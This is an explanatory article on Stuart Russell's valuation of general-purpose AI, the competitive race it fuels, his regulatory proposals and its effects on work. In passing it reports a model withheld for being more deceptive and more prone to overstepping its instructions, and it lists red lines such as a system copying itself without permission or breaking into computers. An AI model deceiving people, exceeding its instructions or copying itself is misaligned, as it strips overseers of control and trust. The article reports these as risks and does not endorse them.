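# Stuart Russell on the economic value of AGI, the future of work and human enfeeblement

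## How Russell arrives at 15 quadrillion dollars, 2019 to 2024

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that machines able to do everything people can do, the goal of his field, would be worth about 15 quadrillion (15,000 trillion) dollars. That is nearly two hundred times what the whole world produced in 2016.

Russell is best known for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it, according to the publisher's note in the 2023 reissue of Russell's *Human Compatible*. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Since about 2013 his research has centred on how humans can keep power forever over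 machines more powerful than themselves, which he calls the control problem. His estimate of AGI's value assumes that somebody has solved this problem and that the machines do what people want.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines general-purpose AI, or AGI, as systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans, or groups of humans, perform well. A year later, he defined it more briefly to the US Senate as machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension. In finance, the net present value of a stream of future income is what the whole stream is worth today, with later income counting for less. The discount rate is the percentage by which income counts for less with each year of delay. At 5 percent, a dollar due in fourteen years is worth about fifty cents now.

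### A tenfold rise out of existing technology

In *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, Russell (2019) considers the goal of giving everyone on Earth a living standard that would be seen as respectable in a rich country, a plainer goal than endless life or faster-than-light travel. He sets "respectable" at the eighty-eighth percentile of income in the United States, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. This was 100,000 dollars a year in the 2016 survey data he cites, while world GDP per head that year was 10,133 dollars. Raising world GDP per head to 100,000 dollars would multiply world output by almost ten, from 76 trillion to 750 trillion dollars a year.

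This target is higher than it sounds, since it is well above actual American GDP per head, which was about 58,000 dollars in 2016. The comparison is also loose, because it sets a survey measure of income against national output divided by the whole population, including children.

Russell starts by observing that the average person cannot consume more than the average person produces, so for people to consume more, output per head has to rise. If ten people can manage a fleet of a thousand driverless taxis, each of them supplies a hundred times as much transport as a driver does today, and the same can happen in the factories that build the cars and the mines that supply the ore. Some Australian iron mines already run almost without people. Each of these special-purpose systems, though, took years of design, engineering and testing. General-purpose AI would make that work unnecessary, because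 one system would hold all human knowledge and skill and would need only different bodies, such as legged robots for surgery or building and wheeled ones for freight. Russell calls this "everything as a service". *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, his slides from September 2020, illustrates it with a journey to Australia, which it puts at a billion dollars and ten years in 1800 and a thousand dollars and one day in 2020.

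World GDP per head has risen tenfold before, between 1820 and 2010, at an average of 1.2 percent a year, but that took railways, electricity, oil, computers and much else. Russell expects AI to produce a similar rise without comparable new inventions, by using what people already have more effectively and at greater scale. The Australian example fits this argument poorly, because the fare fell thanks to jet engines and airports, exactly the kind of new physical equipment he argues is unnecessary. Even if machines do the building and copying a skilled program costs next to nothing, supplying eight billion people still requires robots, power stations and steel.

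### From 13.5 to 14 to 15

In *Human Compatible*, Russell puts the extra income at 674 trillion dollars a year and its net present value at roughly 13.5 quadrillion dollars. He calls the latter a "ballpark figure", reached "in very crude terms", and warns that such numbers are made up unless one can say how AI would produce the extra income. The same estimate of net present value appears in the 2020 slides and the 2022 essay.

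The BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, a page on the Reith Lectures, gives Russell's estimate as 14 quadrillion dollars. In July 2023, Russell told a Senate subcommittee "about 14 quadrillion" in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. He had gone back to 13.5 quadrillion in between, so the 14 looks like rounding.

The 2024 figure is harder to explain. In *AI*, a July 2024 talk at a meeting of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Russell (2024) said it was "easy to show" that AGI would have a minimum cash value of around 15 quadrillion dollars, and probably far more, but he showed no working. He was still using the figure in December 2025, in a podcast interview that Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) summarises. He may have allowed for a larger world economy, or rounded up again. Another guess is that he capitalised the richer world's whole income of 750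 trillion dollars at 5 percent, which gives exactly 15 quadrillion, and forgot to subtract the 76 trillion that people were already earning. The figure's status clearly changed, from a ballpark in 2019 to a minimum in 2024.

### The sum, and what moves it

The 5 percent is Russell's own and he states it both in the book and in the essay, though he writes "discount factor" where economists would say discount rate. A constant yearly gain that starts at once and never ends has a simple present value:

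674/1.05 + 674/1.05² + 674/1.05³ + … = 674/0.05 = 13,480 trillion dollars.

Half of that total comes from the first fourteen years, so it depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Russell accounts for this in a note to the book and in the text of the essay, where he gives 9.4 quadrillion if the growth phases in over ten years and 6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. He does not show his calculation, but steady exponential growth from 76 to 750 trillion, with each year weighted at 95 percent of the one before, reproduces both numbers. This assumes, though Russell does not say so, that the world economy would grow by about 26 percent a year for a decade, or 12 percent a year for two.

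The other results in the table below are not Russell's. They come from changing one thing at a time in his sum.

| Change to the sum | Present value, in quadrillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| None (674 trillion a year at 5 percent) | 13.5 |
| Discount rate of 3 percent | 22.5 |
| Discount rate of 7 percent | 9.6 |
| Whole gain arrives twenty years late | 5.1 |
| Extra income matters less to richer people | 3.5 |
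| World output of 117 trillion rises tenfold | 21.1 |
| World output of 117 trillion rises to the old target of 750 | 12.7 |
| Output grows 2 percent a year, with or without AI | 22.5 |

World output in 2025 was roughly 117 trillion dollars at current prices, and updating Russell's estimate can raise or lower it. If the "respectable" standard of living rises as rich countries get richer, the estimate grows to 21 quadrillion dollars, partly because of inflation. If the standard stays where Russell set it, the estimate shrinks because the world has already made some of the gains he counted.

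The lowest figure comes from logarithmic utility, the assumption that each doubling of income does a person the same amount of good, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars counts as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. On this assumption, the rise from 76 to 750 trillion dollars is worth 76 × ln(750/76), or 174 trillion of today's dollars a year, rather than 674 trillion. Dividing by 5 percent gives 3.5 quadrillion. This is somewhat too low because it treats everyone as having the average income, while most of the gain in Russell's scenario would go to people far below the average, for whom a dollar does more good.

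Fast growth would also raise the discount rate. People who expect to be ten times richer in a decade have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Economists calculate the rate by multiplying growth by a measure of how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, then adding a term for impatience. With logarithmic utility, that measure is one, so under Russell's ten-year version growth alone would put the rate at about 26 percent during the boom, compared with the 5 percent he uses throughout. This correction overlaps with the logarithmic one, so applying both in full would double-count part of the effect. But both lower the estimate, because each further dollar would matter less if AI made everyone rich quickly.

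### Whether it is a minimum

Some of what Russell leaves out would make the figure larger. He assigns no value to new science or longer lives, and he assumes that world GDP stops growing once it reaches 750 trillion dollars. Adding ordinary growth of 2 percent a year raises the total to 22.5 quadrillion. Much of the benefit might also never show up in GDP. Russell expects AI tutors to cost almost nothing per child, so they would add almost nothing to measured output, however much they helped the child. His notes also cite a far higher estimate by the mathematician I. J. Good, who valued human-level AI at one "megaKeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes. Russell converts this to 2,200 quadrillion dollars. Good was thinking mainly of AI's potential to ensure human survival, though he later wondered whether the value should be negative.

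Other things would remain scarce. Land and raw materials are finite, Russell writes, so not everyone will have a mansion in a private park. By 2022 he had added human attention to the things that would become relatively more expensive. He told the Senate that AI can help people use land and raw materials more efficiently but cannot add to the supply, so competition for both should increase as societies get richer. This matters for the estimate because 750 trillion dollars buys the promised living standard only at something like today's prices. If people spend much of their new income outbidding one another for the same building plots, landowners gain and the living standard rises by less than income does.

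The sum also doesn't subtract any costs. GDP is a gross measure, and a world with ten times the output would have to spend a good part of it on building and replacing the machines that produce it. "Minimum" is therefore too strong a word for 15 quadrillion dollars. The figure holds if the change comes almost at once, a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and the control problem can be solved. A twenty-year delay alone would cut it by more than half.

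### What economists expect

Most published forecasts are far below 12 or 26 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper of March 2026, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger 2026). The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, according to the abstract, compared with standard forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. Respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Experts expected growth of around 4 percent in that case. Economists gave the scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. At 4 percent a year, output takes 59 years to grow tenfold.

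Other estimates start from individual tasks. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, multiplies the share of work that AI can affect by the labour cost it saves there, and gets a 0.71 percent gain in US productivity over ten years. Shenk (2026) explains in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* that this estimate rests on the view that AI will reach only about 5 percent of output, because nursing, teaching and the skilled trades have no clear measure of success for a machine to learn from. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts new numbers into the same framework and arrives at 20 percent over ten years, nearly thirty times as much. The difference comes mainly from an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. The calculation extends that trend, holds the mix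 of tasks in the economy fixed, and leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research.

Only the highest growth forecasts are comparable to Russell's. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has scenarios in which growth reaches 18 percent a year. They assume that hard tasks differ from easy ones only in degree and that AI will progress from the easy ones to the hard ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, has suggested growth of 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents his figure alongside a modest case of 2.19 percent, based on Acemoglu. Output would grow tenfold in fourteen years at Korinek's rate and in nine at Aschenbrenner's.

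Acemoglu forecasts the effects of limited AI over ten years, while Russell estimates the value of a machine that matches humans at everything, without saying when it will come; in 2022 he thought it was not close. Both could therefore be right. Russell's estimate does conflict with the views of economists who imagine AI that beats people at many tasks and still expect only 4 percent growth. Shenk describes two things that could keep growth that low: slow-moving licensing, liability and insurance rules, and the tendency of spending to shift towards sectors that machines have not yet made cheap. If a machine really could do every job, the rules would remain an obstacle, but the shift in spending would matter much less, because the only such sectors left would be those where people insist on a human.

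Another reason forecasts for the United States are a poor test of Russell's number is that raising every American from 58,000 to 100,000 dollars accounts for only about 2 percent of his 674 trillion. Nearly all the rest comes from poorer countries catching up, and much of the technology they would need has existed for decades. Russell's case depends on these countries having been held back by a lack of skill and organisation, both of which AI could supply cheaply. AI would help less where the obstacle is bad government, war or a lack of capital.

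### Value to people and revenue to companies

Whatever the right total is, it measures humanity's gain, which no company could collect. If several firms sell general-purpose AI of similar quality, each has reason to undercut the others until the price is close to the cost of running the machines, and the savings reach users as cheaper goods. Abundanist's *The AGI Windfall Mirage* disputes the belief, which it attributes to many heads of AI laboratories and their investors, that the first to build AGI will collect roughly the whole value of white-collar work, about 9 trillion dollars a year in the United States alone. Wages are as high as they are because skilled people are scarce, so once anyone can run another copy of an AI worker, the old wage bill is a poor guide to what the seller can charge.

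Russell's tenfold rise requires the services to reach people who now live on a few thousand dollars a year, and a seller charging rich-world wages for them would never reach those people. A monopolist might keep prices high for a time, and Russell warns that corporations, elites or countries may try to hoard the technology, but the more one company keeps for itself, the further the total falls short of 13.5 quadrillion dollars.

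An investor who discounts Russell's figure by 99 percent can still see why he calls it a magnet. One percent of the yearly gain is 6.7 trillion dollars, with a present value of about 135 trillion, which is more than the world produced in 2025.

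## How the prize drives a race, 2023 to 2026

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, called the value of general-purpose AI a gigantic magnet in the future that pulls harder as people get closer. He has used the image ever since to explain why companies keep building a technology that their own leaders say could wipe out humanity.

### Why the pull grows

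An investor compares the cost of pursuing a prize with its value multiplied by the chance of winning it. Even if the prize is about 135 trillion dollars, one percent of Russell's estimate, spending 600 billion dollars on AI is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by half a percentage point.

Each advance makes the prize look closer and more likely. For an investor who wants a return of 15 percent a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth about four times as much today as a dollar due in twenty. If an advance moves the expected date from twenty years away to ten and doubles the estimated chance of success, the prize becomes about eight times as valuable to that investor. This attracts more money for computers and researchers, which leads to further advances. In a December 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Russell added that spin-offs such as ChatGPT earn revenue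 along the way. Each round of investment also makes stopping harder, because more people would lose money.

The race depends on how near AGI looks, and Russell thinks much of the money is going in the wrong direction. He told the Senate that simply scaling up large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, was unlikely to produce AGI. He also thought companies were unlikely to drop them while billions of dollars a month were flowing in. In his July 2024 talk, he compared the industry to an imaginary aviation business that breeds ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes. When the regulator refuses to certify birds that eat their passengers, the breeders lobby Congress to get rid of the rules.

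The prize's pull also depends on when the gains arrive. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), which hosted a conversation with him. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, AGI might exist for decades before it raises most people's incomes. For an investor who wants a 15 percent annual return, a twenty-year delay cuts the prize's present value by 94 percent. The delay would matter less to a company that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

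### From 20 billion dollars a quarter to 600 billion a year

In 2023 Russell called the huge investments in AI "just a rounding error" compared with the prize. He cited the investor Ian Hogarth's report that eight organisations had raised 20 billion dollars in three months to develop AGI, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation for the same period. A year later people were talking about spending a trillion dollars on a future generation of data centres. Russell said this sounded like a lot of money but wasn't, and it is one part in 15,000 of his estimate of the prize.

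By December 2025 Russell was comparing AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He put that project's budget at about $20 billion in today's dollars and the 2026 budget for AGI at $1 trillion, fifty times as much. By his figures, AGI developers raised enough money in a single quarter of 2023 to pay for the Manhattan Project.

The trillion looks high for the United States alone. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that analysts expected American capital spending on AI to exceed 600 billion dollars in 2026. That is still thirty times Russell's figure for the Manhattan Project, and the Manhattan Project's budget covered several years rather than one. But the Manhattan Project had one purpose, while data centres also run products that people already pay for, so a company with no interest in AGI might build many of the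 same ones.

Investors may well be chasing ordinary profits. They valued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at more than 850 billion dollars in the spring of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. If they accepted Russell's estimate and thought the winning company would keep one percent of the gain, that price would imply that OpenAI had only about a 0.6 percent chance of winning. The hope of selling a lot of software explains the price at least as well. The spending could also be a bubble, with investors buying because prices are rising. In that case the money could disappear quickly, as it did for expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, around the end of the 1980s. While the money lasts, though, a company that falls behind will lose its backers, whether they are hoping for AGI or ordinary profits.

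### Company heads who feel unable to stop

Russell says he has heard about this pressure from the people under it. On 2 December 2025 he gave pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman. He said Hassabis had told him of concerns very similar to his own, "that they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

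Russell went further in the podcast interview, released two days later. He said all the company heads he had spoken to felt trapped, though he had not discussed it with Altman. If one of them announced a halt, he said, the investors who had put up money to get AGI would find a replacement. The companies have safety divisions, but Russell thinks these cannot really block a release. An unnamed head of a leading company had told him that governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded that as the best case because the alternative was losing control altogether.

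Bove reports that in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said he believed every head of a main AI company "wants to disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally". This is second-hand evidence of what the executives want, and they have an obvious reason to blame competition for choices they profit from. The threat of dismissal is also weaker for a founder who controls most of the company's votes. Hassabis, at least, has made a similar complaint in public. At Stanford in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and called for "smart regulation".

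Russell testified at the trial on 4 May 2026, as the only expert Musk's lawyers called on AI technology. OpenAI had tried to exclude him as a "prominent AI doomer" with "speculative" and "alarmist" views, although Altman had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Russell, as The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* points out. The judge limited what Russell could say about threats to human existence, but he told the court that whichever company developed AGI first "would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He called the race "winner take all" and said it was itself a threat to humanity.

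Russell's argument depends heavily on that belief, because a vast prize that everyone would share equally gives people a reason to build AGI but little reason to build it first. OpenAI's lawyers established that Russell had not assessed the company's structure or safety policies, and eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) concludes that he had explained the pressure on AI companies without showing that OpenAI broke a promise. The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle any question about the race.

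Other testimony suggested that fear of a rival came before the prize. Musk said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Powered by AI's *Elon Musk’s only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026) traces today's arms race to the founders' search for capital, which they began because they feared a single organisation controlling AGI. Someone with that fear would find little reassurance even if AGI were worth only a tenth of Russell's estimate.

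### Two companies and one prize

An example with invented numbers shows how sensible companies can end up in a race that both would rather avoid. Companies A and B are pursuing a prize worth 100, and each can either race or wait until it can show that its system is safe. If both wait, they split the prize. If only one races, it takes 90 and leaves 10, but there is a 20 percent chance that uncontrolled AI destroys the whole prize. If both race, they split the prize, but the chance of losing it rises to 40 percent. The table gives each company's average payoff.

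| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 50, B 50 | A 8, B 72 |
| A races | A 72, B 8 | A 30, B 30 |

A does better by racing whether B waits (72 against 50) or races (30 against 8). B faces the same choice, so both race and each expects 30, although each could have had 50 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. According to eWeek, a December 2025 report from the research organisation RAND modelled competition for AGI in the same way and found that the incentives favour acceleration until the competitors can coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks.

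The outcome can change if the risk is higher, say a 50 percent chance of disaster with one company racing and 70 percent with two. If B waits, A now gets 45 from racing and 50 from waiting, so A will wait if it trusts B to wait. If B races, A still does better by racing, which brings 15 rather than 5. This is the position Russell describes, in which each company wants to disarm but not alone, and an agreement that both could check would be enough to end the race.

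Russell quotes lower estimates of the risk of extinction, up to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 30 percent from Musk. If a lone racer creates a 25 percent risk, racing while the other waits still brings a payoff of 67.5. An executive who believed the 25 percent estimate would have reason to break a voluntary pause.

So far, extinction has counted as zero, no worse than bankruptcy. If A's leaders instead count it as a loss, and the risks are the original 20 and 40 percent, waiting is the better choice whatever B does once that loss exceeds 110, slightly more than the whole prize. Anyone who values their own family's survival above a fortune should then wait, even if B does not.

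Company heads may keep racing because they think stopping would make no difference. If the risk is 20 percent whether one company races or two, company A is no safer if it waits while its rival races. It gets 40 by racing and 8 by waiting, and the possible loss is the same either way, so that loss doesn't affect the decision, however large it is. A company head who reasons this way can consistently believe the danger is serious and still race.

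### Proof before release

Neither company's calculation includes the losses of everyone else, who have not agreed to the gamble. Russell compares it to playing Russian roulette with every human being, and he concludes that governments must end the race for all companies at once. In 2023 he proposed applying the rule for medicines and aircraft to AI. A provider would have to show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it, and if it couldn't, "so be it". He admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would rule out exactly the systems that threaten human existence. In 2024 he proposed "red lines" for plainly unsafe behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons. Developers would have to prove that their systems will not cross these lines.

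By December 2025 Russell wanted companies to show that the risk of extinction or loss of control is below one in 100 million a year, which is between the best nuclear plants' risk of a meltdown and the risk of extinction from an asteroid. He said they would need to make their systems millions of times safer. That figure compares a yearly limit with estimates of total risk, but a 25 percent risk spread over 25 years is still about 1 percent a year, a million times his limit.

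Russell says he is not asking for a ban, but in practice the rule would stop AGI development by current methods, since he also says that nobody understands these systems well enough to calculate their risk. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, he concedes that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane. A test before sale would also leave companies free to race in the laboratory, where they could lose control of a system before anyone outside saw it. The statement he signed in October 2025 addresses this risk better, because it opposes even developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and it has broad public support.

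In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed tests including one of honesty, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that the model was more prone to deception and more likely to overstep its instructions than earlier models, and that OpenAI had also paused development of other models over similar concerns. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

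The decision is evidence that a company can stop a product. It is weaker evidence that a company can leave the race, since it can cancel one model and still release the next. Jackson gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. Earlier that month the heads of rival AI companies had called for restraint, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

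### China, and benefits that countries could share

A national rule binds only one country's companies, and American opponents of regulation say it would let China win. Russell calls this a false narrative. In the podcast interview, he said that China has strict AI rules, which forbid systems that could escape human control. He also said that its government cares more about spreading AI tools through the economy than about reaching AGI first. He made an exception for weapons, which he thinks China still wants to build. An American official who fears those weapons therefore has a reason to race other than the 15 quadrillion dollars.

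Russell also argues that states have little need to fight over AI's benefits. He told the Senate that general-purpose AI could be "an unlimited wealth generator" and could therefore drastically reduce conflict over the necessities of life, both within and between societies. Software is easy to copy, and one country can use an AI doctor or teacher without leaving less for others. Every state also has an interest in keeping AI under human control, so he thinks agreement should be possible, as it was on nuclear safety and ozone-damaging chemicals.

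The argument works for knowledge and services but, as Russell himself says, not for land and raw materials. It also fails for military superiority, which by definition only one side can have. Sharing also requires the technology's owners to allow it. Russell described a visit to India in 2025, where ministers hoped AI would speed up the country's growth. He expected instead that robots under American control could undercut Indian producers, and that almost every country might become a "client state" of American AI companies. A government that believes this has good reason to want its own AGI, however easily someone else's could be copied.

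## What work would remain, 2019 to 2026

Russell expects general-purpose AI to take over most of the work that people now do for money, whichever company or country builds it. The term for this worry, technological unemployment, comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. His 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* used it for the loss of work that follows when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes thought the unemployment of his day was temporary. He expected that within a century living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times higher, and people would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts. Their permanent problem would be how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

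In a lecture at Gresham College, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) finds it frustrating that Keynes never explained why an economy might run out of new uses for labour. Russell offers an explanation in *Human Compatible*, although he calls himself "by no means qualified" to pronounce on economics.

### Wider and wider brushes

Russell uses the width of a paintbrush to represent the degree of automation. With a brush one hair wide, painting a house takes thousands of years of labour, so nobody hires a painter. With a one-centimetre brush the nobility can afford it, and with a ten-centimetre brush most homeowners can. Russell treats rollers and spray guns as a brush a metre wide. They make painting even cheaper, but by then most people who want a painted house have one, and the number of painters starts to fall. Once one person manages a hundred painting robots, painting a house takes an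 hour and the trade almost disappears.

An example with invented numbers shows where the turning point comes. A town has 10,000 houses, each painter earns 50,000 dollars a year, and the price of painting a house covers only the painter's labour.

| Brush width | Houses per painter per year | Price per house | Orders per year | Painters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1 | $50,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 cm | 10 | $5,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
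| 1 m | 100 | $500 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 m | 10,000 | $5 | 20,000 | 2 |

The number of painters equals the number of orders divided by the number of houses each painter can paint, so it grows only while orders grow faster than productivity. Widening the brush from one centimetre to ten makes each painter ten times as productive and increases orders fortyfold. The next tenfold widening increases orders only fivefold, so half the painters lose their jobs.

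Russell puts graffiti removal, environmental clean-up and house-building in poorer countries on the rising side of this curve, where robots could create jobs. He expects most industries to be on the falling side in the long run.

Painters who lose their jobs can still find others. Building the robots creates some work, though nobody would buy the robots unless this work cost less than the painters did. More importantly, homeowners who save money on painting spend it on other things, and the businesses that sell those things hire more people. Optimists often cite bank tellers, whose number in the United States roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010 as cash machines spread. Russell replies that the population grew by half in those years and the financial sector more than fivefold, so the machines may not have caused any of the increase in tellers. About 100,000 tellers lost their jobs between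 2010 and 2016.

### A twin for every worker

Employment has recovered from earlier waves of automation because people could still do things that machines could not. When engines replaced muscle, people sold mental work, and Russell asks what they will have left to sell once machines do that too. The savings from cheaper painting will still flow into other industries, but those industries can use machines too. Horses went through both stages. Railways increased demand for them because goods had to be carried to and from stations, and the number of horses in the United States kept growing into the 1910s. Then motor vehicles took over the remaining work.

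Soon after his 2021 Reith Lectures, Russell put the argument more sharply to Pomeroy in *The promises and perils of AI*, a World Economic Forum podcast. He imagined that technology had given every person on Earth a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. He thinks nobody would keep their job.

One twin per person would not be enough to do that. Employers would take the free twins first, but once every twin had a job, employers would still gain by hiring people. The world's population doubled between 1974 and 2022, and the number of jobs grew with it. Russell's conclusion holds only if anyone can copy the twins for the price of the hardware and electricity, which is roughly true of software and may one day be true of robots.

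Even then, some work might remain. Susskind, who has written on what people could do in a world with AGI, points to comparative advantage, the principle that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse than its partner at making everything. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to use machines where their advantage over people is greatest and leave the other tasks to people. But this does not guarantee a living wage. If a machine costs two dollars an hour to run and a person takes twice as long over the same task, no employer has reason to pay the person more than one dollar an hour. Wages could stay high while chips and robots are in short supply, but would tend to fall as companies built more of them.

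Susskind also separates two kinds of technological unemployment. In the frictional kind, jobs exist but the people who need them lack the skills, live elsewhere or don't want them. In the structural kind, there are too few jobs. Russell told Pomeroy that it is hard to turn someone who has driven a truck for 25 years into a carer for old people, which is a frictional problem that good retraining might ease. He also said that the world doesn't need 2.5 billion data scientists, which is a structural problem that no amount of retraining can help with. Structural unemployment requires something close to the twins. The nearer job losses he forecasts, such as three or four million warehouse jobs going to robots that can pick objects off shelves, would cause mainly frictional unemployment if other industries were still hiring.

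### Selling humanity

In 2019 Russell said that people would work in interpersonal services, as therapists, tutors, coaches, companions and carers for children and the old. People know from experience what it is like to hit a thumb with a hammer or to love someone who doesn't love them back, so they have a head start in understanding one another. Customers may also simply want a person. He thinks everyone, not only the helpless, needs help with what Keynes called "the art of life", which includes the ability to enjoy and create music, food, gardens or conversation.

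Much of this work pays badly today. Russell contrasts the bored teenager who minds children for five dollars an hour with the orthopaedic surgeon. Surgeons can reliably mend legs because their training draws on centuries of research, but nobody knows how to improve another person's life in a consistent, predictable way. People still disagree even about how to teach reading. Russell therefore wants a science of human happiness and fulfilment, with trained and certified professions based on it, such as "life architects" who help people plan their lives. He expects this to take decades and thinks it should have started long ago.

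Surgeons are expensive partly because of their knowledge and partly because they are scarce, but life architects would not be scarce if most of the workforce trained for that job. A surgeon can mend many legs in a week, while a childminder can look after only a few children at a time, and parents usually have to pay from their own wages. Better science could make each hour of childcare more valuable, but much of that value would go to the child decades later rather than to the parent who pays.

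Russell has barely changed this answer since. He devoted his third Reith Lecture to the future of work, and according to a notice for the BBC's *AI in the economy* (2021), he proposed investing more in the humanities and arts to raise the status and pay of interpersonal work. He told the Senate much the same in 2023, adding that it ran contrary to current thinking. According to a summary on Podcasts Distilled, he said in the December 2025 podcast interview that AI will replace people in jobs where workers are interchangeable, and so recommended careers such as therapist or life coach to young people.

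Russell's list of threatened jobs changed. In 2019 his main examples were drivers, insurance underwriters and routine programmers, though he also thought some legal jobs were vulnerable. By 2023 he had added writers and artists. In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt that many modern jobs, including the interviewer's and his own, consist of "language in, language out", a description that also fits talking therapy.

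Russell's own definition of AGI also creates a problem for this argument, because such a machine could comfort someone as well as a person can, even if it had never hurt its thumb. The head start he describes can protect workers only until AGI arrives. After that, human jobs in interpersonal work depend on customers wanting a person even when a machine would do the job as well.

### Two camps on basic income

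In April 2020 Russell and Charles-Edouard Bouee, both members of the World Economic Forum's AI council, began a series of workshops called Positive AI Economic Futures. More than 150 people took part, including economists, AI researchers and science fiction writers. Russell told Pomeroy that science fiction worlds can look desirable but "as economies, they don't hang together", while economists rarely invent anything. He recalled a 2015 dinner at Davos where several Nobel laureates called technological unemployment the world's biggest economic problem, and the proposed remedy was private unemployment insurance.

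Russell and Susskind (2021) report in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* that the participants disagreed about whether people need jobs. Some thought people could use their freedom to explore, volunteer and improve themselves. They usually supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult whatever their circumstances. Others saw such a payment as an admission of failure, because it assumes most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. They wanted an economy of interpersonal services instead.

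Russell is closer to the second group. In *Human Compatible* he had already described the basic income debate in nearly the same words and said that the truth lay in between, depending on human psychology. Keynes distinguished people who strive from people who can enjoy things directly, and expected the instinct to strive to fade. Russell doubts that it will. He thinks that lasting fulfilment usually comes from achieving something difficult, and that climbing Everest is different from landing on top by helicopter. He writes that a basic income assumes most people are the kind who can simply enjoy themselves.

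That is an objection to relying on the payment for a good life, and it doesn't weaken the case for the money. In the Reith Lecture, Russell said, "I don't know any near-term solution other than redistribution", according to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*. Free Press Journal's *Massive Job Cut Claim* reports that he warned AI could cut 80 percent of jobs and urged governments to consider both basic income and retraining.

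The workshops produced six scenarios, which range from a world economy ten times larger with widely shared gains to a society where a basic income covers basic needs and people find meaning in unpaid activity. Russell and Susskind write that none is unambiguously achievable or desirable. Three of them keep most people in work, by helping workers move into new professions, by steering companies away from excessive automation, or by giving machines the dull and dangerous tasks. Helping workers change professions and handing over dull and dangerous tasks would suit a world with limited AI. If machines outperformed people at essentially everything, the jobs would survive only through a deliberate choice to hold back automation or a strong preference for human workers. The proposed policies also include better unemployment insurance, which Russell had mocked.

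### Whether customers will want a person

People sometimes care who does a job as well as how well it is done. Susskind gives the example of chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs are now far better than any human player, yet the game is more popular than ever because spectators want to watch people. But chess supports very few professionals. In many other services, customers turned out to want the result. Shoppers accept automatic checkouts and taxpayers use software, although cashiers and accountants once thought personal contact was part of what they sold.

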